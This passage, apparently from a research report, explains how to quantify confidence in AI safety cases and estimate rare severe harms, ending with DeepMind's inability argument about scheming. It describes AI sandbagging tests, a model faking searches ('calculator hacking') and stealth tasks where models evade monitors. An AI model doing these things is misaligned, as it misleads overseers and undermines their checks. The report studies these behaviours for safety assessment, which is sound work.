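This rule also applies to correlated claims, as Bloomfield and Rushby say, although Barrett and colleagues write that it assumes the parts are independent. The chance that at least one part is false equals the sum of the doubts if no two parts can be false together, and is smaller otherwise.

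If the parts are independent, the developer can multiply the confidences instead:

confidence in the top-level claim = confidence in part 1 × confidence in part 2 × … × confidence in part n

For two parts at 90% confidence each, the sum rule gives at least 80% and the product rule gives 81%. The two results are close when the doubts are small and differ more as the doubts grow.

Bloomfield and Rushby also defend multiplying the probabilities of parts that are not independent. The chance that A and B are both true is the chance of A times the chance of B given A. They reason that someone judging one part of a sound argument already assumes the rest is true, so the figure for B is a figure for B given A. This works only if the assessor did make that assumption, and Bloomfield and Rushby offer the sum rule to anyone who finds it too bold to suppose so.

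Suppose the coding company settles for a limit of 1 in 1,000 sessions, which its 3,000 clean sessions can support, and assigns these invented doubts:

| What has to be true | Doubt |
|---|---|
| In sessions like the tests, the agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| The logs record nearly every unauthorised action | 2% |
| The scenarios tempt the agent as much as customers' work does | 10% |
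| The agent doesn't behave better because it recognises a test | 10% |
| Customers won't connect the agent to tools that the tests left out | 3% |

The doubts add up to 30%, so the company can claim at least 70% confidence, or 73% if it multiplies the confidence levels instead. If it quoted only its statistics, it would report 95%. Running ten times as many clean sessions would remove almost all of the statistical doubt, but adding the remaining doubts would still give only 75% confidence.

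Both rules are pessimistic in that they count the agent as unsafe if the logs turn out to be faulty. In that case the company loses its reason for believing that the agent is safe, but the agent may be safe anyway.

### Seven parts and 95%

Barrett and colleagues expanded a small piece of the cyber misuse template to try both rules on it. The claim in that piece is that a developer needs at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the model off. Each of these three limits is itself a claim that needs evidence and a side-claim that justifies relying on that evidence. A further side-claim is that the three activities follow one another without delay, which makes seven probabilities in all.

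They asked how high the seven would have to be, if all were equal, to give 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. By the sum rule, the seven parts share 5% doubt:

1 − 0.05/7 = 0.99286

By the product rule, the answer is the seventh root of 0.95:

0.95^(1/7) = 0.99270

Either way, each part needs about 99.3% confidence. Spreading the doubt unevenly doesn't help much, because if one part were at 95%, the other six would have to be certain.

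Barrett and colleagues use more ordinary figures, made up for illustration, of between 60% and 90% confidence in each part of the argument. The doubts add up to 150%, so the sum rule gives a lower bound of zero for confidence in the whole argument. Multiplying the confidences gives about 17%.

A complete safety case is much larger than this fragment. If it had 70 equally doubtful parts, 95% confidence in the whole would require about 99.93% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3% to be extremely hard to justify for claims about the future, such as the claim that executives would follow an emergency protocol that cost them money.

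### A panel of language models

Every claim at the bottom of the argument needs a probability. A few of these probabilities follow directly from a test record, but many are forecasts. The Delphi method is an established way to make such forecasts. Experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they built a panel from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned the copies 40 roles, including macroeconomist and technology futurist.

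Each copy ran at a setting that makes a model's answers more varied, and gave a probability. If the standard deviation of the 50 answers was below 10 percentage points, the process stopped. Otherwise each copy received the answers and a statistical summary and answered again, for up to five rounds. The final estimate was an average weighted towards the copies whose answers varied least from round to round.

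To validate the method, the researchers gave the panel 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions appeared after 1 December 2023 and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. The last human forecasts on a question could draw on more than six extra months of news, but the panel was still better calibrated.

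The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber template. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, the doubt that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning, at 19%. Over ten runs of the whole procedure, the estimates had standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

That small spread shows the procedure is repeatable, which is useful to an outside reviewer, but it is little evidence of accuracy. Fifty copies of one model share the same training data and blind spots, and giving one the role of economist doesn't give it any evidence the others lack. The weighting also favours a copy that sticks to its answer, whether or not the answer is right. The panel did tend to disagree more when its forecasts were wrong, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.053). The panel differed most from human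 forecasters on political and organisational questions that depended on recent events and strategic decisions, and whether a company would shut down its own model is a question of that kind.

The validation also provides little evidence about the panel's accuracy above 99%, the range the seven-part argument needs, because the panel tended to give moderate probabilities. Even 100 correct answers out of 100 would show only that the panel's error rate was below about 3%, at 95% confidence. Metaculus questions also have definite outcomes, but nobody can look up the answer to a defeater as loosely worded as "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring".

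Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to make these estimates for now, perhaps with help from language models. A newer model might well forecast better than GPT-4o-mini, but it would need its own validation, on questions closer to those in a safety case.

### Which doubt to investigate first

A developer has to deal with every defeater, so the order in which it does so mainly determines how soon it finds a fatal one and how much work it wastes beforehand.

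Barrett and colleagues would start with defeaters that attack the reasoning, because more evidence can't repair an invalid step. Next come those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument, since such changes could make other investigations pointless. They rank the rest by a score:

score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the estimated chance that the doubt is justified. Impact is how much confidence in the top-level claim would rise if the developer refuted the doubt. The team estimates effort on a scale from 0 to 1 and chooses the three weights beforehand.

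Their worked example compares two doubts about the seven-day claim, using illustrative figures and weights of 1. The first is that new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks in the past. Refuting it would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, an impact of 0.08. With a probability of 0.75 and an effort of 0.6, it scores 1.38. The second is that managers under pressure would ignore the shutdown protocol. With a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, it scores 0.85. The developer should therefore look at undetected attacks first.

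Impact hardly affects this result. Without it, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. Adding probability to impact also seems to be a mistake. Suppose two doubts each need an effort of 0.5. One is 90% likely but has an impact of only 0.01, and the other is 30% likely with an impact of 0.5. The formula scores the trivial doubt at 1.82 and the serious one at 1.6. Multiplying probability by impact before dividing by effort would give 0.018 and 0.3, which is a more sensible order.

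Dividing by effort also postpones the hardest questions. The coding company's quick check for a dead network belongs at the top of any list, but finding out whether the agent recognises tests could take months. If the company leaves that until last, it will face the question when the pressure to release is greatest.

The score treats each defeater separately, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. But one experiment may resolve two defeaters, or confirming one defeater may make another more likely.

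### Independent lines and common causes

So far every part of the argument has been necessary. A safety case can also offer two separate reasons for the same claim, either of which would be enough. Such an argument fails only if both lines fail:

chance that both fail = chance that A fails × chance that B fails given that A has failed

If two lines of argument, A and B, support the same claim with 10% doubt each, and they fail independently, 1% doubt remains. If B always fails when A does, the doubt is still 10%, the same as with A alone.

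Suppose the coding company makes a narrower claim, that its agent won't break into a protected system. Its inability argument is that the agent lacks the skill, because it scored low on hacking tests. Its control argument is that network restrictions would stop the agent anyway, because it failed to get past them when staff told it to try. Both arguments depend on the agent having tried its best. If it was sandbagging, it underperformed in both tests, and neither result supports the company's claim.

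Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent is sandbagging undetected, and that this would defeat both lines. Each line also has weaknesses of its own that bring its total doubt to 10%. If the agent isn't sandbagging, each line then fails with probability 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526, and the chance that both fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² = 0.0526

or about 5.3%, more than five times the figure for independent lines. The second line has cut the doubt only from 10% to 5.3%. A third line with the same weakness would bring it to 5.01%, and no number of further lines could bring it below 5%.

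When the argument needs both parts, a shared cause instead reduces the total doubt, because the doubts about the two parts overlap. The table gives the total doubt for two parts with 10% doubt each.

| How the two parts fail | Both parts needed | Either part enough |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 20% | 0% |
| Independently | 19% | 1% |
| With a 1% chance of a shared cause | 18.2% | 1.8% |
| With a 5% chance of a shared cause | 14.7% | 5.3% |
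| Always together | 10% | 10% |

If the parts of an argument tend to fail together, assuming they are independent overstates the doubt when the argument needs all of them, which errs on the side of caution. When the parts are alternative lines of support, this assumption understates the doubt, possibly by a factor of ten. A reviewer should therefore ask for much better evidence of independence when a developer claims that a second line of support makes up for weaknesses in the first.

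Common causes can be ordinary. In the seven-day example, Barrett and colleagues point out that detecting attacks, revising the safety case and switching the model off might all depend on the same budget, staff and research. The coding company could remove one common cause by having skilled people, rather than the agent, attack the network restrictions. Sandbagging would then defeat only the inability argument. But both arguments might still depend on the same logs or the same simulated network, so the company should list the ways each could fail and look for any that appear on both lists.

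Newer methods try to account for these differences in the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a formula for each step in the argument based on why it has several subclaims. The subclaims may cover different circumstances, or they may address the same circumstance in diverse ways. In the second case, confidence can rise from one level of the argument to the next. Their older rules treated every step as if all its subclaims had to be true, so confidence could only fall. They still consider those rules appropriate for some steps.

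Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For r favourable pieces of evidence and s unfavourable ones, the usual formulas are

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

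Eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. If a second, independent source has the same results, the method pools the evidence and belief rises to 0.89. If the sources are dependent, the method averages them and belief stays at 0.8.

This helps by making the analyst's assumption about independence visible, but the assumption can still be wrong. Herd and colleagues define opinions as independent when they rest on distinct bodies of information. Opinions based on the company's hacking tests and network tests could meet that definition because the tests share no data, but a sandbagging agent would still have spoiled both sets of results.

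Herd and colleagues also guard against counting one doubt several times. If three branches of an argument assume that the logs work, adding up the branches could count the doubt about the logs three times. In their method, the analyst can keep the assumption as an explicit condition. When the analyst includes the assumption in a figure instead, the method marks the assumption as used so that nobody applies it again higher up in the argument.

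### The case against the numbers

The best-known criticism of these methods is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016). The two NASA researchers examined twelve published techniques. Five used Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities), six used theories that keep uncertainty separate from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, the researchers reproduced each technique's own example, then altered it to see whether the answer still made sense.

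They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the others had no example they could reproduce, and they found no suitable way to vary the example for the third. Six of the nine could hide missing or contrary evidence, and three gave results that depended on how broadly the analyst happened to define each hazard. Some of the nine had other faults specific to the technique.

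A plain average can hide a hazard that the developer ignored. If an argument covers 21 hazards and the developer has dealt fully with 20 and ignored one, the average is 95%. The sum and product rules do better, because both give zero. But their results depend on how the analyst divides up the claims. If the coding company split its claim about customers' tools into ten kinds of tool and put 3% doubt on each, that part of the sum would rise from 3% to 30%, although nothing about the agent had changed. A more thorough argument can therefore score lower than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that deleting a whole branch raises the calculated confidence, even though the argument may now be incomplete.

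A counterexample shows only that a technique can't be trusted in every case. It might still do better on average than unaided judgment. Graydon and Holloway reply that its supporters have to demonstrate this with controlled experiments or historical studies, and that most of them had offered only a single example with a plausible answer. Two groups had done more:

- One group tested its technique on 31 master's students. On a five-point scale, the technique differed from the students' judgments by about as much as the students differed from themselves when they repeated an assessment. But the researchers had also used the students' answers to set the technique's parameters.
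- Another group surveyed 21 safety experts after showing them a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but none of them had data on whether it did.

Practitioners seem to be sceptical of quantitative methods too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and only one positively.

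Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the failed techniques were meant both to judge whether an argument is sound and to measure how much confidence it deserves. Their own approach settles soundness first, so they would never calculate confidence for an argument that ignored one of 21 hazards. Deleting a branch would also prompt an objection before any calculation, because the remaining subclaims would no longer entail the claim above them.

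This answers the counterexamples about missing evidence fairly well, provided the assessors notice what is missing, but it doesn't meet the demand for experiments. Bloomfield and Rushby report that their newer method avoids the problems in Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but avoiding known errors doesn't show that its answers are accurate. Their earlier method also let assessors adjust or override a calculated figure by hand, partly to offset the penalty for thoroughness. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce and compare.

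Bloomfield and Rushby accept that using numbers carelessly can do harm. Before the Challenger space shuttle was lost in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about how its seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on risk calculations that understated the uncertainty. A regulator who sees "73%" for the coding agent could similarly overestimate or underestimate the risk by treating an invented doubt of 10% as a measurement.

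The figures are more useful for finding the weak parts of an argument. In the coding company's table, the doubts about tempting scenarios and recognised tests make up two-thirds of the total. Even if the company halved both and left the other figures alone, they would still tie with the doubt about its statistics as the largest. The company should therefore spend its next month on more realistic scenarios and a better positive control before it pays for more sessions. It should also recalculate with each doubt at the highest and lowest values its experts can defend. If the release decision changes within that range, the company needs more evidence about that part of the argument.

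## Estimating the risk that remains

Even if the coding company's claim is true, some risk remains, and its size depends on how much customers use the agent. An agent at the limit of one unauthorised action in 10,000 sessions will take about 100 such actions in a million sessions. If 1 in 1,000 of those actions does severe harm, such as deleting a hospital's records, the agent will cause about one severe failure in every 10 million sessions.

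| Sessions | Expected unauthorised actions | Expected severe failures | Chance of at least one severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that failures are independent. If customers share a badly worded instruction, the average stays the same but the failures may cluster.

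The table also assumes a known rate. The company's 3,000 clean sessions rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, so there could still be about 1,000 unauthorised actions in a million sessions. The clean sessions also provide almost no evidence about how often severe actions occur. To estimate that, the company has to extrapolate from its tests, replay past use, start from a defensible prior belief, or model how the harm would happen.

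### Forecasting from the worst test results

A test with no failures doesn't show how close the model came to failing. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one in one of every thousand runs on average. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

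They convert each probability p to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about maxima, suggests that near the top of many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose the line shows that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. A developer who has not seen any harmful answers could therefore forecast that the worst of 10,000 queries will produce one about 1 time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 time in 60.

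Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

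The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually fairly good but occasionally useless, and the developer can't tell from a forecast alone which kind it is.

The forecasts reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking a forecast required scoring the larger set. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to billions of queries, but they haven't tested that. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries in response to the model.

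*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how the forecast can fail. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. If these prompts differ in kind from the rest, the line fitted to the test results describes only the rest. In the paper's tests on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated how likely the worst prompt was to draw a reply beginning with an offensive word for all eleven models.

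Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst cases fall on the line. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. The developer would then need a separate check, as with any test used in training.

### Measuring one rare answer directly

A forecast is only as accurate as the probabilities it starts from. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of forecasting from precisely estimating the probability of an individual rare event.

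Importance sampling is one solution. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, adjust a model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy, collect its answers, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe copy are harmful, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate for the original model is

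(50 × 1/1,000) / 500 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000, from only 500 answers. In their experiments the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the unsafe copy by repeatedly shifting effort towards half-finished answers that seem to be heading for the harmful result.

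Checking one answer per query can miss most of the queries to which a model sometimes gives harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when Angell and colleagues took its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries. Harmless-looking changes in wording can also greatly change the risk. For one question about demeaning someone because of their gender, rewording raised another model's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. That model was Phi-4.

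Angell and colleagues studied single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Their method needs access to the model's internals and a reliable judge of harm. A coding session has hundreds of steps, which makes the weights much harder to control. The coding company also can't use the tail forecast on its existing results, because it ran each of 300 scenarios ten times without a failure. Every scenario therefore has an estimated failure probability of zero, and there is no line to fit. The company would need a graded score, such as how close the agent came to contacting an outside system.

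### Replaying past conversations

A developer can use real customer requests instead of extrapolating from invented queries. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation takes a conversation that a user had with an earlier model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then looks for misbehaviour in the replies. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast rate of that fault after release, which OpenAI can later check by running the same grader on real traffic.

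*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes tests on four GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations and covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results, but they had revised those predictions after the model's release, following improvements to the method.

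In OpenAI's best-known result, the simulation predicted the right direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for standard tests built from difficult past prompts. The 13 cases come from three releases, two of which the researchers analysed in hindsight, and include only kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5. With so few cases, a 95% interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from about 64% to almost 100%. Across all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the standard tests in 16.

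Three of the standard tests' six errors involved extremist content. The tests found no such content in any of the models, so they couldn't show whether a model was getting worse. They predicted no change between releases, but the real rate rose or fell by factors of 2.5 to 18.

A developer can also forecast that rates of misbehaviour will stay the same as in the last model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. In the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation came closer in 8. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

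The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute the error to differences between the simulated and real software, and estimate that without them the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. This estimate is encouraging if they have fixed the problem, but another developer could have a similar mismatch and discover it only after release.

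Replaying a coding session is harder, because the new agent may run commands that the old one didn't. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, giving it access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool responses. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The coding company could replay its previous agent's sessions this way, but realistic sessions don't guarantee an accurate forecast of the failure rate.

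Deployment Simulation misses two kinds of harm that matter greatly for residual risk, one of which is harm too rare to appear in the simulation. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI's search for new kinds of misbehaviour after release has the same problem. It found none in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, but it was designed to detect only problems more common than about 1 in 35,000. A problem just below that threshold would occur more than 28,000 times in a billion conversations.

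The other is harm too new to appear in past traffic. Users ask a model for what they think it can do, so old conversations contain few requests that only the new model could fulfil. They also contain no use of new tools and no attacks that have not yet been invented. OpenAI's data left out business customers, outside software connected to its models, and conversations with attached files. OpenAI rightly presents the simulation as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming.

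### Starting from the worst defensible belief

Conservative Bayesian inference combines the record of real operation with whatever the developer already had good reason to believe. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior, a probability for every possible failure rate. Few experts can justify one, and when there are no failures to learn from, the answer depends heavily on the parts they made up. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below some target. They then use the prior that fits this belief and gives the least favourable conclusion, as in the worst-case bound from Bishop and colleagues.

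Suppose the coding company aimed for a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 and has confidence c that it succeeded. It wants to claim a limit of 1 in 10,000. The worst prior puts c exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the rest just above 1 in 10,000, where an agent that breaks the limit has the best chance of a clean record. After n clean sessions, confidence in the limit is at least

c(1 − 0.00001)^n / [c(1 − 0.00001)^n + (1 − c)(1 − 0.0001)^n]

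| Confidence in the target beforehand | Confidence in the limit after 3,000 clean sessions | Clean sessions needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 84% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 92% | 8,300 |

The company needs fewer sessions than the 29,956 the zero-failure bound requires if its prior evidence is strong, and more if that evidence is weak. If the target had been looser than the limit, say 1 in 5,000, the method would guarantee no confidence, however many clean sessions followed. This is because all the belief could lie between the two rates, where the agent meets its target but breaks the limit.

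Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records that contain failures, provided the assessor can also state the lowest failure rate such a system could have. If the company puts this rate at 1 in a million, one failure raises the requirement in the 80% row from 17,300 sessions to about 62,300. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a proof that, after fixing a fault, it is more cautious to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero.

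The prior belief is the weak point. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, built and checked in similar ways, met their targets, but nobody has such a record for frontier AI agents. They also suggest relying on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by ordinary means, which for the coding company would be the network restrictions.

### Extending use in stages

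Suppose engineers' checks justify 90% confidence that the restrictions have no flaw at all, and the restrictions have since blocked all 3,000 unauthorised connections that testers attempted. The other 10% of belief could sit at any failure rate. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) cites a proof by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo that the worst prior for this type of problem has only two points. Here one point is a failure rate of zero, and the other is whichever rate makes a future failure most likely. The worst-case chance that the restrictions keep working is then

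- 99.6% for the next 300 attempts,
- 97.4% for the next 3,000, and
- 92.7% for the next 30,000.

The company can promise a good deal about a period no longer than its past experience, though little about the distant future. The staged release of aircraft described earlier, which *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* calls a "bootstrap", relies on this. If the company doubles its record at each stage, every new stage starts with at least a 97.4% chance of no failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports that Bishop and colleagues have worked out a similar staged release for self-driving cars.

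With staging, we can still guarantee only a 90% chance that the restrictions never fail, because a flaw may be too rare to show up in any finite record.

The calculation also holds only if the company notices every failure and keeps the system and its use much the same. Salako and Muhammad show that vague records can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use the records cautiously. Their example is a car's safety monitor whose log shows that the monitor made an error, but not whether it missed a danger or braked unnecessarily. The company's logs should similarly distinguish a stray web request from an attempted deletion.

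Evidence from an earlier version or setting carries over only in part. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that has completed 200 trips through scenarios in a new area without failure. Adding up to 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises confidence from 84% to only about 90%, where it levels off. More driving in the old area can't raise this limit, which depends on the claims the assessor can defend about the two areas. A developer that replaces its agent every few months will face the same kind of limit each time.

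### Multiplying the steps to harm

A scenario model can cover a harm that has never happened. It breaks the path to the harm into steps, estimates each one, and multiplies. For the deletion of hospital records, the coding company might use these invented figures for a billion sessions:

| Step | Estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The session has access to a hospital's live database | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million sessions |
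| The agent takes an unauthorised action there | 1 in 10,000 | 100 actions |
| The action deletes or corrupts records | 1 in 20 | 5 incidents |
| The backups fail | 1 in 10 | 0.5 permanent losses |

The result is one permanent loss in every 2 billion sessions, which no test could measure directly. This is far below the 1 in 10 million assumed at the start of the section, mostly because so few sessions involve a hospital. The company would therefore need similar models for its other severe harms.

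The estimates are uncertain, so modellers usually give each step a range and run a simulation that draws values from those ranges thousands of times. Suppose the experts are 90% sure of being within a factor of 3 on each of the four steps. If their errors are independent and log-normally distributed, the total is 90% likely to be within a factor of 9, or between 0.06 and 4.5 losses per billion sessions. The average is about 1.2, more than twice the central estimate of 0.5, because the high values pull it up. If the errors are all in the same direction, the total could be wrong by a factor of 81 even if no step is wrong by more than a factor of 3.

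The research organisation SaferAI has built models of this kind for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) begins with the risk from attackers who have no AI, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Human experts or language models then estimate how much an AI system with given benchmark scores would change each part of the risk. A Bayesian network combines the estimates, and sampling from it gives the increase in expected harm and its uncertainty. A developer can see which tactics AI helps most and which estimates add most to the uncertainty.

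A 2025 example safety case for misuse safeguards, cited in SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), applies similar reasoning to a deployed AI assistant. A red team measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer puts that figure into a model of how many would-be attackers the extra effort would stop. The developer can then update its risk estimate as new ways around the safeguards appear.

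Converting a benchmark score into an attacker's chance of success is the hardest part to defend, because it rests on judgment and there are few real attacks to check it against. Comparing estimates from people and language models, as SaferAI does, can reveal disagreement, but both may make the same mistake. The multiplication also gives the wrong answer when steps are linked. For example, careless hospital administrators may give the agent too much access and also neglect the hospital's backups, so the last step is most likely to fail when the earlier ones have failed. The total also leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of, however likely it is.

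### Comparing the methods on rare, severe harms

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail forecasting | Risk scores for a sample of queries | The highest risk among many more queries | The sample lacks a rare, dangerous kind of query |
| Deployment Simulation | Past conversations and a grader | Rates of misbehaviour after release | The harm is too rare or too new for past traffic |
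| Conservative Bayesian inference | A partial prior belief and a record of use | A guaranteed minimum confidence in a limit | Nobody can defend the belief, or the system changes |
| Scenario model | A path to harm and an estimate for each step | Expected harm, with a range | A path is missing, or the estimates are wrong or linked |

Nobody has checked any of these methods against the outcomes that matter most. Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts of the worst case with at most 90,000 queries. OpenAI checked its simulation mainly on faults that occur between once and a few hundred times in 100,000 replies. Either method could be reliable where it was tested but wrong by orders of magnitude for a failure that happens once in 10 million sessions. Conservative Bayesian inference has a mathematical proof, but it guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the prior belief. Scenario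 models cover the widest range of harms but have the least evidence of accuracy.

A method's good record on common faults is some reason to trust it on rare ones, provided both arise in the same way. A model that occasionally gives a rude answer may do so for the same reasons at every scale. A catastrophe is more likely to need an unusual combination, such as a skilled attacker, a newly added tool and a broken safeguard. We can learn little from common faults about how often those coincide.

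The company would therefore do best to build a scenario model and use the other methods to replace as many of the model's guesses as possible. Its past traffic can show how many sessions involve a hospital. Replayed sessions can give a first estimate of how often the agent takes an unauthorised action in them. If the company adds network restrictions, conservative Bayesian inference can limit how much they lower the estimated risk. Experts would then estimate only the remaining steps, and the company could say which figures came from data and which from opinion.

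The company can also check part of the model this way. The hospital model predicts 100 unauthorised actions and 5 damaging ones for every million sessions with access to a hospital's live database. If the company sees 50 damaging actions in the first million sessions, its estimate of permanent losses is probably about ten times too low, even if the backups have worked every time.

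## What developers have claimed and what reviewers found

The coding company's safety case is hypothetical, and real ones are still rare. Google DeepMind has published a detailed argument about scheming, Anthropic publishes risk reports and system cards, and OpenAI has published guidelines for a kind of case that it is still learning to write. Readers can compare these documents by what each developer claims, how confident it says it is, how it handles passes that may be due to luck, and who outside the company has checked the work.

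### DeepMind's argument about scheming

A model schemes when it knowingly and covertly pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, set out Google DeepMind's inability argument about this danger. The top-level claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. It rests on two premises:

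- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
- The model does not have both.

Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and "top human-level" means as good as the best 5% of people. Situational awareness is a model's ability to understand itself and its circumstances and to use that understanding. Harm would require both abilities, so DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of them.

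The first premise rests mainly on a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues say that measures such as code review and security monitoring have historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. A model under similar oversight would therefore need similar skill to do either.

The second premise rests on sixteen test tasks. Testers openly told the model to do things such as reason stealthily or break rules, because they were measuring what it could do rather than what it was inclined to do. In each of the five stealth tasks, the model has an official job, a secret goal and an automated monitor to evade. For example, it manages a to-do list from a user's email while trying to make the user miss a meeting, and must hide the evidence. In the eleven awareness tasks, the model works on a user's computer under an unexplained restriction, such as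 a disabled database tool. It has to notice the restriction and change its own settings to remove it.

The safety case holds as long as the model succeeds at fewer than 4 of the 5 stealth tasks or fewer than 9 of the 11 awareness tasks. The tested models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded at 2 stealth tasks and 3 awareness tasks. DeepMind would also apply the result to a model's immediate successors.

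This rule is quite permissive because of the "or". A model that solved all eleven awareness tasks would still count as safe if it solved only three of the stealth tasks. But DeepMind set a low bar for success on each task, which is cautious when arguing that a model lacks an ability. A model succeeds at an awareness task if it solves the task in more than 20% of attempts. It succeeds at a stealth task if it does better than the average of the top half of the human participants, which is much easier than matching the best 5%. Phuong and colleagues chose the top half because they had so few participants, and they concede that the exact thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary".

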